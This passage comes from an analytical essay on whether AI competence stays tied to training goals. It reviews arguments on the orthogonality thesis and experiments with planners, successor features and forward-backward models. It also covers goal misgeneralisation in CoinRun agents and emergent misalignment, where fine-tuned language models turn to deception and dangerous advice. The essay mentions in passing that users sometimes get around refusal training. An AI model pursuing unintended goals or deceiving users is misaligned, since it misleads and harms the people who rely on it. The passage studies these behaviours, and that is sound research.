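Millidge's broadest claim is that being able to pursue any goal makes an agent less efficient, whatever its architecture. Such an agent must learn and keep information that its present goal does not require, and it must give up shortcuts that work only for that goal. He places designs along a trade-off curve, with fully interchangeable goals at one end and efficient specialists at the other. He thinks the curve's slope, which he does not estimate, may determine whether the future contains a few very general AI systems or many narrow ones.

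He presents the trade-off as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when their results are averaged over all possible problems. The theorem supports this only weakly, because most of the problems in that average have no pattern for a learner to find, whereas real goals are all pursued in the same world, under the same physical laws. What an agent learns about bending steel will help it make paperclips or build a bridge. The results on information and model capacity are better reasons to expect a trade-off.

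Even if serving many goals takes far more resources, an agent with one goal can avoid much of that extra demand, and this applies equally to making paperclips and curing disease. Millidge's argument therefore gives some support to the orthogonality thesis on the design reading, which he accepted as its core, because if specialisation makes a capable agent easier to build, it does so for pointless goals too.

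An agent with an ambitious goal can probably leave less out of its model of the world. Bostrom's sand counter has many different subgoals, and by Grimm and colleagues' reasoning, this variety would make its model more accurate. A highly intelligent specialist might therefore have to learn much of what a generalist knows, which would weaken the link between its competence and its final goal.

A tie between competence and training goals can still affect which combinations of goal and ability are common. One commenter on Millidge's essay suggests that developers could easily redirect an agent trained on long strategic games towards seeking power, but not towards friendly conversation. For an agent trained to chat, the reverse would be true. If so, the goals that are easy to give an AI will change as developers change what they train it to do. This is a reason to be careful about forecasts based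 on the orthogonality thesis, but it leaves the harder combinations possible.

### Beliefs and values in bounded agents

Taylor's obliqueness thesis (2024) is that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing every agent to the same ones. She rejects both the idea that intelligence leaves values untouched and diagonality, her name for the idea that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same values. Her thesis covers all agents with limited computing power, whether or not they learned from reward.

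Taylor also objects to arguments for orthogonality that rely on idealised agents. Standard decision theory, like the planner with a replaceable utility function, allows any utilities to be combined with any probabilities, which makes orthogonality look obvious. She argues that starting from such agents assumes extreme intelligence, because the calculations are too large for any real agent to follow the theory exactly in a complex environment. It also assumes the separation in dispute, since the theory defines beliefs and values separately. A defender of orthogonality would need to show that agents which can only approximate the theory also keep them separate.

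Some agents with limited computing power, such as a route planner on a phone, keep their beliefs and values separate, so this limit does not by itself force the two together. Taylor's objection still matters, because neither a route planner nor the uncomputable AIXI shows that a highly intelligent agent with limited resources would keep them separate.

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are hard to tell apart even in ideal agents. Suppose that Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. For her, carrying an umbrella is worth 8 if it rains and costs 1 if it stays dry, so its expected benefit is

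0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

Ben thinks the chance of rain is 40%, but the umbrella is worth only 4 to him in the rain and costs him 4/3 on a dry day. His expected benefit is the same:

0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 4/3 = 0.8.

If the same scaling applies to all their options, Ann and Ben will always make the same choices, even if both hear the same forecast and revise their probabilities correctly. Someone who saw only their choices could not tell whether Ben expects more rain than Ann or minds it less.

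This is a problem for anyone who tries to infer an agent's values from its behaviour, but less of a problem for the constructive argument, in which an engineer builds the agent and knows which part holds the probabilities and which holds the utilities. An observer could also ask Ann and Ben for forecasts and compare them with the weather.

Her positive model of a bounded mind is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It becomes confident of statements that it can prove. Its probabilities for statements that its axioms neither prove nor disprove can settle at different values depending on how it started, though they must stay consistent with its other probabilities. Like beliefs, these probabilities change as the algorithm computes. They also resemble values, because more computation need not bring two such algorithms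 into agreement. If real minds contain many states of this sort, engineers cannot simply divide a mind into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed.

Changes in an agent's concepts raise a related difficulty. Suppose an agent wants every clock in the galaxy to strike noon at the same moment. When it learns relativity, it discovers that whether distant events are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion. Its old goal does not specify an observer, so the agent has to choose an interpretation. Taylor doubts there is a neutral rule for making such choices, because any measure of how well the new goal matches the old one would itself reflect a preference.

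She applies this reasoning to Arbital's argument that humans could easily work out how to make paperclips if aliens paid for them. A person paid this way makes paperclips because of beliefs about the aliens, and greater intelligence would change those beliefs, including which aliens are honest and what they would count as a paperclip. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would not care whether the aliens were honest, but it would still have to decide what counted as a paperclip, perhaps after learning from physics that matter is very different from what it had thought.

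Taylor's arguments support a tendency in bounded agents, and perhaps a disadvantage for those that try to keep their goals unchanged, but they do not show an impossibility. She thinks something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent. Her rough intuition is that intelligence and values are three degrees away from lining up completely, where a commenter prefers 60, though she admits she is not sure what the number measures.

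These arguments also don't show that skill learned for one goal is useless for another. The agent with the clocks has different values because of what it learned, but it could use relativity to pursue any of the new versions of its goal.

### The cost of keeping a simple goal

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maker could keep translating "paperclip" into its latest description of reality, but argues that the effort would put it at a competitive disadvantage. It would also have to resist changes to itself that made its motives more adaptable. Rivals that directly valued intelligence and a wide range of options would have to do neither, so they might win.

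This would require extra work in every architecture, and the amount would differ between goals, so it threatens the strong form of the thesis. However, lumpenspace doesn't estimate how much work. An agent that wants paperclips needs a new translation only when its concepts change in a way that affects paperclips, and the translation could take a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources. A rival that wanted more intelligence would have a similar problem, because after each change in its concepts it would have to decide what now counted as intelligence, which is harder to define than "paperclip".

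The argument also fits poorly with the idea that competence stays tied to training goals. lumpenspace compares AI with humans, whose drives evolved for survival and status but who now build rockets and ruin their lives over chess. If this comparison is right, skills developed for one goal can keep growing after that goal changes.

### The argument from evolved intelligence

Heylighen (2026) makes the widest claim, arguing in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Organisms evolved knowledge and values together because both helped them survive. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it would cause illness. Vision likewise highlights dangers and opportunities and filters out most of the background.

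Heylighen extends the argument from organisms to any intelligence that operates in the real world. An agent cannot examine every possible consequence of every action. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns already allows roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, and ordinary life allows far more. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem. Heylighen argues that values act as filters, directing attention to the few relevant things. An agent with only a paperclip-counting utility function would lack these filters. It could not even finish listing possible obstacles to its plans, such as termites, sunspots and nesting birds. He concludes that no amount of intelligence would let such an agent pursue its goal across the open world.

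This is a claim of impossibility, and if correct, it would count against even the weak form of the orthogonality thesis for goals like making paperclips. It is hard to deny that an intelligent agent needs some way to find what is relevant, but relevance depends on the goal, and a filter for what matters to paperclip production need not contain any human values. The worker the aliens pay would easily ignore sunspots and pay close attention to the price of steel. That worker's ability to notice things evolved for survival, but it can serve a purpose that evolution never favoured.

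Chess programs are a more direct counterexample. They have a single rigid goal and cannot examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, but they beat every human player because they have good methods for choosing which moves to consider. Heylighen can reply that such methods are specific to their domain, and he does say that heuristics tend to depend on the type of problem. But he would then be giving up the claim of impossibility for the more modest claim that learning what is relevant to a goal takes work, which is close to Millidge's point about specialised skill.

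Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models. They learn from human writing, which contains values as well as facts, so he expects their answers to be correct and morally acceptable by default. In his view, a language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never suggest using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

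Other parts of his paper weaken this argument. He says that language models take their goals from users' prompts and have acquired preferences, whereas organisms have inherent values. He also says that developers must train models to refuse requests for bomb instructions or blackmail notes, and that users can sometimes get around this training. A model that needs such training already has some of the relevant skill, and a user who gets around the training can direct that skill to a harmful goal. The values a model absorbed from human writing may make it reluctant to help, but they have not removed its ability to help.

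## Whether a separate planner can apply learned knowledge to new goals, and at what cost

A policy can be limited to its training goals even if the knowledge behind it is useful for other goals. A courier who has driven only one route has also learned how the streets along it connect, and can use this to plan a different delivery in the same area. If trained agents are like the courier, the limit comes from how a policy stores its skill, and engineers can avoid it by giving the knowledge to a separate planner. Otherwise, learned competence is itself limited to the training goals, and the constructive argument fails for learned agents in general.

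Engineers have tried several ways of separating an agent's knowledge from its goals. These methods differ mainly in how much of the work the agent does before it is given a new goal.

### Planning with a learned world model

An agent that plans with a world model does no goal-specific work until it has the goal. An engineer trains the model, or recovers one from an existing policy, which Richens and colleagues proved possible for sufficiently competent agents. The engineer then writes a scoring function for the new goal. At each step, the planner proposes sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where they lead, and scores the predictions. It takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the resulting state.

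Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared a planner of this kind with five trained policies. All six methods learned from recordings of a dot moving around two rooms joined by a door, and the recordings contained no rewards. The planner's model turns each image into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change the list. The cost of a plan is

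Σ ‖ goal − predicted state ‖, summed over the steps of the plan,

where both terms are lists of this kind and the planner looks for the lowest total.

To test a new kind of goal, Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of this cost and replaced the goal with a pursuer's position. Without further training, the planner then steered the dot away from the pursuer by maximizing the distance between them. Four of the trained policies could not attempt the task because they were goal-conditioned and accepted only places to reach as input. The fifth, HILP, learns to move in any direction through a learned space, so the researchers could reverse its instructions too, but it escaped less successfully than the planner.

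Switching the planner's goal from approaching to fleeing leaves everything else fixed, as the constructive argument requires. The switch is an easy one, though, because both goals depend on the same facts about movement. Sobal and colleagues did not train an agent specifically to flee, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse, if at all, the planner performs than such an agent would.

The planner was less successful than the trained policies on ordinary goals. With 3 million steps of good data, it reached goals in the other room 79.6% of the time, compared with 86.0% to 96.4% for the goal-conditioned policies and 100% for HILP. It was also slower, taking 13.44 seconds to complete a 200-step episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for one of the trained policies.

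The planner compared much better with the other methods when the data was poor. When no recording passed through the door, it succeeded 34.4% of the time, while the goal-conditioned policies fell to between 8.4% and 26.3% and HILP stayed at 100%. With only a few thousand steps of experience, the planner succeeded almost half the time, more often than any of the trained policies. In a separate maze experiment, it was the only method that reliably found its way through new layouts after training on five others.

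A planner with an adequate world model can also fail if its measure of distance to the goal is misleading. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) kept a world model fixed and trained a small component to adjust this measure. Success rose from 54% to 98% in a world divided by a wall, and from 82% to 96% in a maze. In the walled world, the adjusted measure closely matched the length of the actual route, which can be long even when the goal is just behind the wall. The model already held the knowledge the planner needed, but each task required its own adjustment, so changing the goal still took some training.

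These models learned without rewards, which makes them easier to reuse. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) notes that models trained throughout on one fixed reward adapt poorly when the objective changes. It contrasts them with rats, which can explore a maze without a reward and then act as if they had a full map once a reward appears. The planning experiments therefore show that an agent can acquire knowledge in a form it can use for new goals, but not that every agent trained on particular goals has done so.

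### The cost of search

An agent that plans 10 steps ahead, with 5 possible actions at each step, has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences to consider, and each further step multiplies that number by five. A trained policy chooses its next action with one pass through its network, no matter how distant the goal is.

Practical planners avoid checking every sequence of actions. In a world with only 100 squares, many sequences pass through the same squares, so a planner can work backwards from the last step, finding the best action for each square at each step. With 10 steps and 5 possible actions, this takes 10 × 100 × 5 = 5,000 checks and still finds the best plan. The method becomes impractical when there are too many states to list, as there are for a robot with dozens of joints.

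Planners for such robots usually sample action sequences. The cross-entropy method tries some random sequences, keeps the best few, and draws new ones that resemble them. Five rounds of 300 sequences would cover about one in 6,500 of the possibilities in the example, and might miss the best one.

Subgoals can reduce the search further. If the agent must be in a certain doorway after five steps, the planner can search the two halves separately, which leaves 2 × 5⁵ = 6,250 sequences. With 20 doorways to choose from, the total is 125,000, still about an eightieth of the original number. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) applies this idea by planning at several timescales. The method is also meant to limit the prediction errors that build up over a long plan.

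Engineers can also train a network to do the planning. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a learned planner that reached its goals in 92% to 100% of attempts across four simulated environments and outperformed the cross-entropy method in each comparison. Such a planner relies partly on amortised competence, so it may fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) reports that a fast policy trained to imitate a planner could not recover from states unlike those the planner had visited. The paper's system therefore checks whether the current state is familiar and returns control to the full planner if it is not. Engineers set the threshold for familiarity to balance speed against reliability.

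Extra search does not always help. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) examined a robot system that generates several candidate plans and selects one, and found that its selector did worse than choosing at random. The result covers a single configuration, but it shows that generating many plans is not enough without a good way to judge them.

### Successor features

Successor features let an agent do part of the calculation in advance. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, assume that reward is a weighted sum of events the agent can recognise, such as picking up an object or going through a door:

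r = φ · w.

Here φ records which events occur at a given step, and w gives the worth of each. The successor features ψ are the totals of these events that the agent can expect if it takes a certain action and then follows its present policy, with later events counting for less. Because reward is a weighted sum of events, the value of the action is the same weighted sum of the totals:

Q = ψ · w.

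Suppose that a household robot recognises three events: delivering a parcel, opening a door and watering a plant. Its present policy gives ψ = (2, 1, 0). If only deliveries matter, then w = (1, 0, 0) and the value is 2. A new owner who dislikes open doors and wants the plants watered might set w = (0, −1, 3). The value is then

(2 × 0) + (1 × −1) + (0 × 3) = −1.

The robot needs no search or new experience to work this out.

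However, the answer shows only that the old policy of delivering parcels is a bad way to look after plants. A better policy that opened one door and watered one plant would have ψ = (0, 1, 1) and a value of 2. The robot cannot derive that policy from (2, 1, 0), because these totals describe only what happens if it keeps behaving as it does now. A world model is more useful here because it predicts the results of actions that the old policy would never take.

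An agent with several old policies can do better by calculating the value of each action under every policy and taking the action with the highest value. Borsa and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. If the estimates are accurate, the agent does at least as well as it would under the best old policy, and it can do better because it may switch between policies. But if none of the robot's policies ever waters a plant, every total for that event is zero, and the robot can serve its new owner only by leaving the doors shut.

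The theory also ties performance to the training goals. With accurate estimates, the shortfall from the best possible value is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (largest size of φ) × (distance from w to the nearest trained weights),

where γ is the discount on later events. If γ is 0.95, the first factor is 40, so the guarantee says little unless the new goal is close to an old one.

Some rewards are lost entirely because no choice of w can express them. Suppose an agent visits rooms A and B equally often, and its only feature is 1 in both rooms and 0 elsewhere. A user wants it in A and not in B, so the reward is +1 in A and −1 in B. The weight that fits this reward best is zero, because any other weight adds more squared error in one room than it removes in the other. The agent would then behave as if the rooms didn't matter. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and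 colleagues, 2025) describes this as the extreme case. More often, translating a reward into weights loses only part of it.

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that training features only to predict the next state tends to make the features of different states more alike, which reduces the range of rewards they can express. When they added a term to the training objective to keep the features diverse, their method matched or beat more complicated ones. Rakelly and colleagues' proof that a predictive code is sufficient for every reward assumed ideal learning, which ordinary training did not achieve here.

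A recent test suggests that an agent can perform well below its ability when a new reward is poorly translated into the task vector w. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested HILP, which uses successor features, on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks whose rewards it had not trained on. HILP succeeded 31.1% of the time when w was fitted to the reward in the usual way. An agent built on the same features but trained directly to reach goals succeeded 37.7% of the time.

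The usual method minimizes total error over all states. Since only a few states earn the reward, it can get them badly wrong and still fit well overall. Tu and colleagues added a term that pushes the rewarding states above the rest, and HILP's success rate rose to 39.1%. The calculation took less than a second and did not change the learned policies. The goal-trained agent was still better at some manipulation tasks, such as handling two cubes.

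Giving the agent more features did not help. On one maze task, the usual method's success rate fell from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500, while the new method's fell from 87.7% to 79.6%.

### Forward-backward representations

HILP is one approach to zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts on a new reward without further training or planning. Forward-backward representations are another. They start from the successor measure M(s′ | s, a), which measures how much time the agent will spend in each future state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy, with later visits again counting for less. For any reward function, the value of the action is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the reward of its state.

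A table of M for every policy would be enormous, so two networks approximate it. The backward network B turns each state into a short list of numbers. The forward network F produces a list for each combination of state, action and task code z. Multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the products estimates M, relative to how common s′ is in the data. During training, the program draws many task codes and trains a policy for each one. Each policy chooses the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

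When a user supplies a new reward, the agent takes three steps:

1. It works out the reward for a sample of stored states.
2. It multiplies B(s) by the reward for each state and averages the results to get z.
3. It follows the policy for that z.

For example, if three sampled states have B values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and rewards of 0, 0 and 3, then z = (1, 1). If F is (2, 0) for going left and (1, 2) for going right, the scores are 2 and 3, so the agent goes right.

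Unlike a single set of successor features, this method can supply a policy suited to the new goal, because training has prepared policies for a range of codes. But the codes are short, and there are far more possible rewards than codes, so different rewards must share a code. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that the purpose of such methods is to decide which rewards to "lump together under the same policy". The best policy for a code is the best one for the average of the rewards that share it, and it may suit some of those rewards badly.

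The codes chosen for training are also a kind of goal range. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method only "pseudo reward-free", because training still depends on sampling tasks. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) drew the training tasks from recorded behaviour instead of at random, which improved performance on new rewards by an average of 20%.

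To "reach the goal" can mean to stay at a place, to arrive at an exact time or to arrive before a deadline. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, imagine an agent that can cross a river by a slow bridge or by a jump that usually fails. With plenty of time the agent should take the bridge, but if it has to arrive almost at once, the jump may be its only chance. They prove that the three kinds of goal can require different policies, and conclude that no skill-learning objective of the kind they study is best for all three. A planner can take the deadline into account when it scores possible plans, but searching through them takes computation.

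### A humanoid with 45 new rewards

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) made one of the most direct comparisons between flexible agents and specialists. They trained a forward-backward model to control a simulated human body with 69 control signals. The model practiced for 30 million steps and had about 29 hours of recorded human motion to imitate, but received no task rewards. They then tested it on 45 rewards for movements such as jumping, crawling and raising the arms.

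Each specialist trained from scratch on a single reward using TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers also tested a planner that predicted outcomes using the simulator's exact dynamics, and Diffuser, which plans with a learned model.

| Agent | Work required for a new reward | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 30 million steps of practice | 249.7 |
| Planner with exact dynamics | At least 30 minutes of search per episode | 178.5 |
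| Diffuser | About 5 hours of computing per episode | 85.3 |
| Forward-backward model, 25 million parameters | About 10 seconds of calculation, once | 151.7 |
| Forward-backward model, 288 million parameters | The same calculation with a larger network | 179.9 |

On average, the smaller forward-backward model achieved 61% of the specialists' performance and the larger one 72%. The larger model did about as well as the planner with perfect predictions and required no search. The smaller model had more trouble reaching particular poses, succeeding 48% of the time, compared with 66% for the larger model and 98% for specialists.

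The returns may exaggerate the practical difference. When 50 people watched videos of the reward tasks, they judged that the smaller model and the specialists succeeded about equally often, and they found the model's movements more human-like in 83% of cases. But the model struggled with movements far from its motion recordings, such as those on the ground, as we would expect if narrow training were the cause of such limits.

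Sikchi and colleagues kept the model's network fixed and used practice only to adjust the task code, which has hundreds of numbers compared with the policy's millions of weights. After 20 episodes, performance on the humanoid tasks had risen by about 40%. The agent evidently already had better policies than the one it selected when it translated the reward into a task code. The more successful of their two methods could restart the simulation from any state, which would be difficult with a real robot.

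The improvement did not appear on Tu and colleagues' own nine tasks. With 20 episodes of practice, average success across five types of feature fell from 28.7% to 27.7% with one method and to 20.8% with the other. Their improved translation raised it to 35.1% without any practice.

### What flexibility costs

These results partly support Millidge's claim that being able to pursue any goal makes an agent less efficient. The humanoid model performed 28% to 39% worse than the specialists, and Sobal and colleagues' planner was slower and less successful than trained policies when data was plentiful. But HILP equalled or beat goal-trained agents in two comparisons, so flexibility does not always visibly reduce performance. Those agents had trained on many goals, however, and a specialist in one goal would have been a harder test.

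The tradeoff also depends on how many goals an agent has to serve. Training 45 humanoid specialists for 30 million steps each takes 1.35 billion steps, while the flexible model trained for 30 million. A developer who needs only one movement is better off training a specialist, but one who needs dozens may prefer the flexible model even if it performs each one less well.

*World Action Planner* (2026) makes a similar point about planners and agents that imitate experts. In a world with S states and A actions, where a task lasts H steps and the agent may fall short of the best result by ε, planning wins only once the number of tasks exceeds roughly

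H⁴ × S × A / ε.

The planner has an advantage because it learns the dynamics once and reuses them for every task. With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, the formula gives a threshold of 5 million tasks, but it omits constant factors and does not reliably predict the threshold in practice. The result also requires that the planner can score tasks it has never seen.

Whether planning saves time also depends on how often the agent pursues each goal. Sobal and colleagues' planner took about 13.3 seconds more per episode than a trained policy. If training a new policy took an hour, planning would take less total time for about the first 270 episodes and more after that. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a world model can supply simulated experience for training a policy as well as predictions for planning. An agent could therefore plan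 when a goal was new, then train a policy for it in the model if the goal kept coming up. Millidge's trade-off would still exist, but the agent would spend the extra time on planning mainly when its goals changed.

The planner with exact dynamics is a small working version of Armstrong's Oracle construction, in which a limited agent chooses its actions by consulting a perfect predictor. It earned 71% of the specialists' average return. Because its predictions were never wrong, the shortfall must come from the plans it failed to consider or from how it compared them. This supports the earlier worry that an agent may leave much of an Oracle's foresight unused if it thinks of too few plans to ask about. The result does not refute Armstrong, because a longer search with the same predictions could find better plans, and his argument concerns what is possible regardless of the resources required.

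Learning an accurate Oracle is also difficult. When Tirinzoni and colleagues gave the same kind of planner a learned model of the body, it did badly on every type of task. Planners have applied learned knowledge to new goals successfully in rooms and mazes, but with much less success when controlling a complicated body.

### How the cost changes with capability

A single comparison between a flexible agent and a specialist cannot settle whether competence itself is tied to goals. The more important question is how the cost of accepting any goal changes as agents become more capable. Suppose that researchers choose a level of skill c and a varied set of goals, including kinds that the flexible agent has never practised. They could then measure

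R(c) = (cost of a flexible agent that reaches level c on every goal) / (cost of a specialist that reaches level c on one goal).

Both resource totals should include data, training and computation while acting. A planner postpones work until it acts, so leaving out that computation would understate the resources it needs. The researchers should repeat the measurement for different numbers of goals and different amounts of use.

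If R stayed near 3 as skill rose, a highly capable agent with a replaceable goal would cost about three times as much as a specialist. The tie between goals and skill would then be a matter of how they are stored, and the constructive argument could rely on such an agent. If R instead rose with skill from 3 to 30 to 300, separating goals from skill would become more expensive at the levels of intelligence that the orthogonality thesis concerns. Agents that could pursue any goal might still be possible, but developers would have a growing reason to build specialists. The weak form of the thesis would survive, because it needs only a specialist for each goal.

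The humanoid experiment comes closest to this measurement. Increasing the network from 25 million to 288 million parameters narrowed the gap with the specialists from 39% to 28%, which suggests that larger agents can be more flexible. But the researchers changed the network's design at the same time and compared both versions with the same specialists. To estimate R, they would have to enlarge the specialists too, and record the resources each kind of agent needed to reach the same return.

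## Whether competence survives when an agent's goal changes

Some agents come to pursue a goal that nobody gave them, and others change their goals during further training. If competence is tied to the trained goal, these agents should lose skill when they pursue a different one. Otherwise, they should pursue the new goal about as well as its difficulty allows.

### Agents that run past the coin

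Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

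The agent did pick up some coins, since many lay in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, compared a normally trained agent with a baseline agent that got the coin 55.5% of the time. The trained agent got it 3.63 percentage points more often, and the paper suggests that even this small advantage may have come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

This looks like good evidence that skill and goals are separate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how an agent that plans with a world model and a learned reward model could be skilled but have the wrong goal. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model only makes the agent better at planning towards that wrong goal. The CoinRun agent had neither model, only a network that turned images into actions, but it also pursued the wrong thing skilfully.

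However, the agent had practised the wrong behaviour in training, where reaching the end of the level always meant reaching the coin too. Nobody replaced its goal. It may never have had the goal of getting the coin, in which case it kept doing what it had always done.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines this condition precisely. A level fails to distinguish a substitute goal from the intended one if every policy that is optimal for the substitute is also optimal for the intended goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one training level in 100 distinguishes the two goals. A policy that always pursues the substitute then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average score could produce it.

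Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random, instead of at the end, in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them anywhere in the level. This did extend its goal range, but the agent had crossed the rest of the level in every practice run and already knew how to move there.

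Langosco and colleagues' other agents also turned to goals that overlapped with their training. One learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The gem was new, but finding a route to it was no different from finding a route to a line. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, even though half were useless.

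These cases show that the same skills can serve two goals that the agent practised together, but not what would happen if the new goal required different practice. A CoinRun agent whose goal became staying as close as possible to the enemies without touching them would need movements it had never had reason to learn.

### Training a second goal on top of the first

A clearer change of goal occurs when an agent is trained for one goal and then for another, as in Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agents saw a small maze as an image and earned a reward for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained one agent for each of 12 objects, then trained eight copies of each agent, each for a different second goal, which made 108 agents including the originals. They tested every agent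 on 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on, and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score based on three quarters of an agent's choices. Excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

The first goal still influenced these preferences after the second stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross favoured blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had started with the red cross.

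Brown and Young explain both effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training adjusts those values until the sum reaches a target. In a simplified version, suppose the target is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between its features. Red ends at 1.5 and cross at 0.5, while diamond stays at 1. An agent trained on the red cross alone would value red and cross at 1 each.

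The full model makes some features easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. When fitted to all the agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear-cut pairs. A version that ignored the order of the training stages fitted almost as well, but one that ignored everything before the last stage did much worse. An agent's goals therefore depend on its whole training history, even if the order usually matters little.

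It is harder to tell whether the agents kept their skill, because Brown and Young did not score it separately. Their sample training curves show that reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. This could have happened even if the agent navigated as well as before. In a maze that contained only the new object, an agent still looking for the old one would have wandered. Reward did not drop for some pairs of goals, because the agent had already learned to head for a feature of the second object.

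The quick recovery suggests that the agents kept their ability to get around walls and only had to learn what to head for. A more direct test would compare the length of each route with the shortest possible one. It would also help explain why agents typically failed to pursue many objects at all. An agent that never reaches a green ring may be unable to get there, or it may not tend to try. Even perfect routes would be limited evidence, though, because reaching a red cross takes the same skill as reaching a blue diamond.

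### Language models with an unfamiliar aim

Researchers can give a language model almost any goal in words, so they can vary its goal much more than they could for an agent in a maze. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested whether models still played tic-tac-toe well when its aim was described in unfamiliar terms. In one version, two players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. This game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30.

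Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table shows the percentage of each model's moves that a perfect player could have made, excluding positions where every move was equally good.

| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Three numbers adding up to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 97.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 98.6 |
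| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Two models played clearly worse with the unfamiliar aim, but the other four played at least as well as before. Recognising the old game does not fully explain their success. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries for the number game, yet played almost perfectly. The models also wrote more before each move as the disguises became harder, so they may have made up for unfamiliarity with extra reasoning, as a planner does with extra search.

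The disguise changed how the aim was described but not which positions were good, so a model that recognised the game could use everything it knew about tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý could have changed the goal itself by keeping the ordinary board and making the player who completes a line lose. A model that had only memorised good moves would then play badly, while one that could work out the consequences of its moves should adapt.

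### Fine-tuning that changes behaviour

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can change what a model does without any instruction. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. If skill depended on the original goals, models changed in this way should also have become less able.

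Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured both changes. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. They measured misalignment as the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest possible increase. If a model deceived users in 20% of replies before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. They measured ability with science questions, arithmetic problems and tests of how well the models followed exact instructions. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points.

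| Model | Shift towards misalignment | Change in ability | Change in share of coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
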